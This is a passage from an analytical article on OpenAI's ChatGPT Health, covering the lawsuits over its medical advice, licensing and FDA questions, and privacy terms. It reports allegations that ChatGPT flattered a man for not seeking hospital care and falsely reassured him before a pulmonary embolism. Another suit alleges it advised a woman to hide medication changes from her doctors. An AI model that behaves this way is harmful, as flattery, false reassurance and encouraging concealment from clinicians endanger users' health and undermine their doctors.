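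The parents are suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition, and under a new California law on AI and medical licenses. They want damages and an order pausing OpenAI's health products. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Retiring the model protects future users but doesn't settle who is responsible for a death in 2025.

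### Winters: five weeks in a recliner

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman on July 22, 2026, the day before the wide launch of Health in ChatGPT. A year earlier he had nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, quotes many of his conversations with ChatGPT, which his lawyers selected. The account below follows their allegations.

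Winters saw doctors for about two years before he was diagnosed with a gut disorder and chronic prostatitis in 2024. He started using GPT-4o that June, mostly for everyday questions and Bible study. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it offered a treatment plan without telling him to see a doctor. In March it gave him a daily dosing schedule for two supplements.

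On June 4 he had a dizzy spell and typed in his blood pressure readings. ChatGPT ruled out some conditions and called others likely, mentioning a neurologist only in passing. Four days later he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. He went on leave and spent most of his time in a recliner, which ChatGPT assured him was the right thing to do. It attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It also said he was already doing 90 percent of what a specialist clinic would recommend.

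On June 10 he had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photo from the floor, and it explained how to get back to the recliner but did not tell him to get medical help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It later told him that his condition would not count as serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. It also approved the use of two antidepressants together, with little warning about side effects.

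Hours before the embolism, Winters told ChatGPT that his groin was tender, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". On the morning of July 13 he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. The hospital found massive clots in both lungs, and one of his doctors rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis in writing.

Winters's lawyers argue both that staying in the recliner caused his clots and that clots were already forming while ChatGPT kept him away from doctors who might have found them. The hospital doctors blamed immobility, but they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, immobility in the recliner could not have caused those first clots, because the dizziness began before he took to it. The claim about delay therefore looks stronger, and Winters emphasizes it in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly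 Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, where he speaks of six weeks of symptoms that ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI can respond that emergency staff didn't find the problem on June 8 either, and that people around him were urging him to see a doctor. His lawyers answer that ChatGPT undermined that advice.

They also write that the disclaimers disappeared as he came to rely on ChatGPT, but their own evidence suggests that the disclaimers only became rarer. In June, ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist and said medication could help "with a skilled provider". The standing notice, which told users only that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that they should check important information, was a weak warning for someone the chatbot was praising for staying home.

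Winters brings eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and a privacy claim about interference with his thinking. One claim is against Altman personally. Some passages seem to come from earlier suits. The lawyers ask for "survival damages", which normally go to the estate of someone who has died, and they object to ChatGPT encouraging "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which did not happen to Winters. The lawyers can correct these passages, but the errors make the complaint easier for OpenAI to attack.

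Besides damages, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to permanently destroy GPT-4o and to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment and end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this request covers Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it in place of medical care, diagnosis or treatment, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026).

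### Rosenthal and Wan: changes to medication

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, published in October 2026. He accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by giving medical advice without a license. His case is close to what Simo described to Hyman, when she said ChatGPT had suggested drugs her doctors had not considered, though she reported a good result.

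Another suit concerns the death in February 2026 of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They also allege that it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If the allegations are true, OpenAI will find it harder to treat the problem as limited to 2025.

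### Whether a court should halt the health product

Nelson and Winters both used GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT and came to harm months before ChatGPT Health existed. Yet the plaintiffs in both lawsuits ask the court to halt ChatGPT Health.

To win that request, Winters needs to show that the health product shares the fault that injured him. His lawyers say ChatGPT Health has GPT-4o's "foundational architecture", but the log from the Mount Sinai study lists GPT-5 mini as the model. Their argument about the features around the model is better. ChatGPT remembered Winters's history, agreed with him warmly and kept offering further help. He had uploaded X-rays and lab results, much as Simo had uploaded her records, and the health product makes uploading them easier. A newer model with the same features might mislead people in the same way.

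They would need evidence that it does. The complaint relies mainly on the Mount Sinai study, whose emergency figure comes from just four vignettes. The lawyers also misread the study. Its finding of "inverted" alerts was about the suicide-risk alert, but they take it to mean that ChatGPT Health became less likely to recommend the emergency department as cases became more serious.

OpenAI can reply that Winters never used the product, that its newer models score better on health tests, and that a halt would take help with lab reports and appointments away from people who benefit from it. A halt would not have prevented either injury, since both men were using ordinary ChatGPT. People with access to the January health space also had most of their health conversations in ordinary ChatGPT.

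The built-in refusals Winters demands would apply to those conversations too. Such refusals might well have prevented the advice he received, but they would probably also have blocked the warning about Simo's antibiotic. A narrower order, such as requiring ChatGPT to direct people with dangerous symptoms to urgent care, would better address his injury. The complaint also requests an audit but does not specify how safe the product would have to be to pass.

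### A business move or a response to demand

Tech Justice Law, the nonprofit that helped bring both suits, came out against ChatGPT Health five days after its January launch. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on the Introduction of ChatGPT Health* (2026), its attorney Melodi Dinçer called the launch a "strategic business move" by a company struggling to make ChatGPT worth its costs. She argued that OpenAI would gain access to intimate health data and might also be able to keep evidence out of court by claiming medical privilege, which protects what patients tell their doctors.

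Her concern about privilege seems overstated. The privilege generally belongs to the patient, who can waive it, and Winters has put his own conversations before the court. OpenAI would also struggle to claim a doctor's confidentiality while insisting that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

Simo told Hyman that OpenAI was mainly responding to existing demand. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reports that the company described the purpose as providing useful health and fitness information. Both accounts can be true, since a company can make money by meeting a real need. Motive matters less in court than what OpenAI knew about the risks. Winters seeks punitive damages, alleging that OpenAI consciously disregarded them.

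### Medical licenses and the FDA

Winters's claim about unlicensed practice relies on two provisions of California's Business and Professions Code. Section 2052 prohibits practicing medicine without a license. Section 4999.9 bars AI developers from suggesting, through terms used in a system's advertising or functions, that the system holds a health care license or that a licensed human is providing the advice.

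The AI provision took effect around January 1, 2026, after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism, which is a serious problem for both suits. Tech Justice Law cites ChatGPT's clinical confidence and its use of Winters's history as examples of violations, but a court may not treat either as a claim to hold a license. Wan died after the provision took effect, so her parents may face less of a timing problem.

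The remaining question is whether a company practices medicine under Section 2052 when its software produces a diagnosis. If the court says yes, Winters could benefit from a California rule that presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken due care. Nippon's suit against OpenAI makes a similar argument about lawyers' licenses, after a woman used ChatGPT to file 21 motions in a case against Nippon. OpenAI says Nippon's suit has no merit, according to the ABA Journal.

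The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but as of May 2026 it did not regulate health chatbots, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. Federal law defines a device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. OpenAI's disclaimer is therefore important, and KALW (2026) notes that OpenAI might fall under FDA rules if it had designed the product for diagnosis.

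The Harvard students argue that the disclaimer shouldn't be decisive, because the FDA can also consider a product's design, its actual use and what the company says about it. Simo's public stories about drug choices would then be useful evidence against OpenAI. The students' claim that the FDA is obliged to act is weaker, because knowing that people will use a general chatbot for diagnosis is not quite the same as intending them to. Under Winters's proposal, a court would order an audit similar to the safety review that the FDA has not required.

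States have been more active. The students count more than 200 state laws on chatbots, mostly narrow ones about transparency, consumer protection and children. An executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 authorizes the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so some may not last.

An early ruling against another chatbot company, Character.AI, favors the plaintiffs. The judge let most of a family's claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. In California, a related suit against OpenAI with similar design and warning claims joined a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, on February 3, 2026, according to Tech Justice Law. Decisions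 there on whether ChatGPT counts as a product could also affect the medical cases.

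## What protects the medical data

Simo got her antibiotic warning because she had already given ChatGPT her medical records. Anyone who wants the same help has to hand over theirs, which puts their privacy at risk even if all of ChatGPT's answers are right.

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. Whether it applies to a record depends on who holds the record, not on how sensitive it is. HIPAA therefore doesn't usually cover chatbots, and patients who share their records with one lose some control over them, as Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School explains in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026). Federal law gives patients the right to move their records to an app of their choice, but records that patients upload to a consumer AI platform largely fall outside HIPAA, according to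 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that sharing records with ChatGPT Health removes their HIPAA protection. This applies only to the copy ChatGPT Health receives, and the hospital still has to protect its own.

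HIPAA covers only some of the medical data that OpenAI receives. OpenAI sells hospitals ChatGPT for Healthcare and signs the agreements that HIPAA requires of a hospital's contractors. HIPAA applies to a lab result that a hospital sends OpenAI under such an agreement, but not to the same result when the patient sends it through the consumer product. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* confirms that the company doesn't offer these agreements for the consumer product.

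HIPAA also protects less than many patients assume. In an article that Techdirt republished in September 2026, law professor Jennifer Oliva points out that hospitals and insurers can sometimes share or sell even the records HIPAA covers, or give them to the government.

### What the remaining laws can enforce

Geoghegan argues that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time. She is right that the US has no comprehensive privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's broken promise as a deceptive practice. It brought such a case against BetterHelp, an online therapy company, alleging that BetterHelp had promised confidentiality and then shared users' mental health information for advertising. b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* also cites the FTC's authority, along with state privacy laws, though b.well supplies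 the medical records connection and has an interest in reassuring people. But patients can't sue under the FTC's statute themselves, and a company can still announce different terms for the future.

The FTC also has a breach-notification rule that requires health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when someone obtains their health data without permission. The FTC counts a company's own unauthorized sharing as a breach. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the rule may apply to products like ChatGPT Health. The FTC can seek fines for violations, but the rule doesn't restrict uses the patient has agreed to.

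Washington state's My Health My Data Act goes further. Companies need consent to collect or share health data beyond what the requested service requires, and people can demand deletion. Both the state and individuals can sue. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it. OpenAI accepts in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) that some of the information people give Health in ChatGPT may fall under both laws. Patients elsewhere depend on whatever protections their own state provides.

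### Whether a court can get the data

A court order can compel OpenAI to disclose the data. OpenAI's notice allows the company to disclose personal data when the law requires disclosure, or when the company believes in good faith that it does. The notice also allows disclosure to protect people's safety and in connection with a business transaction, which could include a sale of the company.

Courts can obtain hospital records too, but HIPAA adds steps. A hospital that receives a subpoena without a judge's order generally needs assurance that the party seeking the records has tried to notify the patient or to get a court order protecting them. An article quoted by EPIC says that lawyers in civil cases could get data from ChatGPT with far fewer procedural steps. The lawyers could also demand the chats from the user.

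Deleting a chat helps only if the data is gone before a court order arrives. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons, according to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026). The legal exception can be broad. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order lasted about four months. The Winters suit is unlikely to clarify any of this, because its privacy claim is about interference with his thinking.

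### From a separate space to a shared one

In January, OpenAI promised to keep health conversations, files and memories (facts that ChatGPT saves about a user for later conversations) separate from the rest of ChatGPT. Information from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, could flow into the health space, but health information would "never flow back". OpenAI also said it would not train its models on anything in the space, use it for advertising or show ads there. In most answers on its help page, OpenAI ruled out training without qualification, but in the answer about HIPAA it said only that it did not train on the data "by default".

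Storing health conversations apart from ordinary ones was normal at the time. An April article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared five health AI products launched within three months, and all five did this.

OpenAI dropped the separation in July because more than 70 percent of testers' health conversations were taking place outside the space, even though a feature was supposed to suggest moving there whenever someone raised a health question. According to Fierce Healthcare, a product team member told reporters that people struggle to keep health separate from everything else they talk about.

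The 70 percent figure means that the space protected only a minority of the testers' health conversations. Testers didn't necessarily want ChatGPT to use their records outside the space, though. Some may have stayed in ordinary chats because their question had nothing to do with their records.

The July terms protected connected data wherever the conversation took place. If ChatGPT used a connected record while planning a meal, OpenAI would not train on that conversation or use it to target ads. This better protected people who connected their records but chatted outside the health space. People who connected no records lost a protection. In January, anything they wrote in the health space was exempt from training, but from July their general ChatGPT settings applied to any conversation that used no connected data.

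Without the separation, a medical fact can turn up where the patient doesn't expect it. OpenAI's own examples of such settings include choosing a restaurant and planning a weekend with family. ChatGPT can also act in other connected services, such as by sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. OpenAI added checks on whether such sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT sometimes asks for confirmation.

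Users can restore part of the old separation by creating a project, a kind of folder, with its own memory. OpenAI kept the January testers' old health chats in one. But new users have to find and set up this option themselves, while in January the separation was built in.

### Three pieces of information under the July terms

Suppose a woman connected her hospital records to ChatGPT in August 2026 and asked it to explain a high blood sugar result. In that conversation she mentioned that she was trying to get pregnant, and ChatGPT saved this as a memory. A week later, in an ordinary chat about a letter to her employer, she typed that she had depression. ChatGPT didn't use her connected data in that chat.

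| | Blood sugar result from a connected record | Depression diagnosis typed into an ordinary chat | Pregnancy plans saved as a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can OpenAI train on it? | No, nor on the chat that used it | Yes, unless she has opted out | Not on the original chat; the terms set no separate rule for the memory |
| Can OpenAI target ads with it? | No, nor with the chat that used it | The health terms don't prevent it | Not with the original chat; the terms set no separate rule for the memory |
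| Who gives permission? | She approves each use or chooses "always allow" | She gives no specific permission; her general settings apply | She allows memories in general by leaving the feature on |
| What remains after she disconnects the hospital? | OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days; details in the chat stay until she deletes it | The whole chat, until she deletes it | The memory, until she deletes it |

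The depression diagnosis has the least protection, although many people would consider it the most sensitive of the three. OpenAI can train on ordinary chats unless the user opts out, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Opting out doesn't affect data that OpenAI has already used. In September, some users on a technology forum reported that the training setting had come back on after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

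Memory is a weak point in the July design. OpenAI said ChatGPT would not create memories directly from connected data, but it could create them from a conversation about that data. A memory could later come up in an ordinary chat that used no connected data, and that chat would follow the general training setting. A fact from a protected conversation could reach the training data this way.

Disconnecting the hospital removes OpenAI's synced copy of her records, but not what she and ChatGPT have already written about them. To remove that too, she would have to delete the conversations and ChatGPT's memory.

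### What OpenAI changed in September and November

At the July launch, ChatGPT asked before using connected data unless the user had chosen to always allow it. In September, OpenAI changed the default for new health connections to "Allow low-risk actions", unless the user had already picked another setting for connected services. The menu lists this option after "Allow read actions", so the new default presumably lets ChatGPT read a lab result without asking each time. Users can still choose "Always ask". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that she would like people not to be "forced to be opted in by default", but she is also wary of choices that demand a lot of thought. Her objection applies here because most people never change a default.

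The November change is more serious. In July OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used connected data, whatever training setting the user chose, and that promise was still on its help page in early November. The privacy notice of November 19 replaced the promise. OpenAI still does not train on the synced data itself, but depending on the user's settings, it may now train on conversations that refer to that data and on content derived from it. Under the notice, users can also choose to keep memories out of training.

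The hospital's file on the woman in the example stays out of training. But if ChatGPT repeats her blood sugar result while explaining it, OpenAI may train on that conversation unless she has opted out. The point of connecting her records is to discuss them, so what remains of the July promise protects her much less than the original did.

OpenAI says in the notice that it is changing the terms to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". Real conversations would probably help with that, and users can refuse to have theirs used. The notice doesn't make clear whether the new terms cover conversations from before November 19, when the stronger promise still applied. That could matter legally, because the FTC warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of people's data could be unfair or deceptive.

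The advertising promise is narrower too. In July it covered both connected data and the conversations that used that data. The November notice rules out ad targeting only for synced data and doesn't mention conversations. This doesn't prove that OpenAI uses them for ads, but patients can no longer cite the notice as assurance that it won't.

Simo oversaw only the January terms, since OpenAI made the later changes after she had stepped back. Those changes confirm what Geoghegan warned the day after the January launch, that OpenAI could change its terms at any time.

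### Joined records and advertising

Simo answers the privacy worry by arguing that keeping records apart also hurts people, as her antibiotic story shows. According to Goldman, she said at the press preview that patients were using AI to "connect the dots" in a system not built to see the full picture. The IAPP article accepts that there are real clinical reasons to combine data, and cites a paper that calls a user's medical history a safety requirement for health advice.

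Simo could add that people were already putting records into ChatGPT. She did so herself, using the ordinary version, without the extra encryption and deletion terms that OpenAI now applies to connected data. But people who paste in a report can remove the patient's name first, as Mary Beth Schoening did with her husband's MRI, whereas a connected record is tied to the patient's account from the start.

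*When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen, 2026) lists privacy violations and discrimination among the possible risks of uploading whole health records. Such a record may include old diagnoses unrelated to the patient's question. In ChatGPT, it can also be in the same account as years of conversations about work, money and family, so one subpoena or stolen password could expose both.

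OpenAI also sells advertising. It announced its test of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, nine days after it launched ChatGPT Health. Simo was running the business side of the company at the time, and her two previous employers, Facebook and Instacart, sell ads. On April 30, when she was already on leave, OpenAI updated its US privacy policy to say that it may receive information from advertisers, such as what users buy from them, to measure how well the ads work. According to Paubox's *OpenAI ad policy update puts healthcare AI governance back in focus*, only users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan see ads during the test, and OpenAI says it does not share conversations, memories or personal details with advertisers.

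The Keyword, which covers the advertising business, describes an exchange in which advertisers send OpenAI data about purchases and OpenAI sends limited user identifiers to its ad partners. The exchange needn't involve medical information, but it is in some tension with the assurance about personal details. The Keyword also cites a report that OpenAI aims for about $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Targets that large give OpenAI a strong reason to learn more about what its users might buy, and users' health problems are a good indicator of what they might buy.

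When OpenAI announced its ad test, it said it would not place ads near sensitive topics such as health and mental health. That rule covers where ads appear, so it keeps an antidepressant ad out of a conversation about depression, but it doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from using a diagnosis typed in August to choose an ad shown beside a recipe in September.
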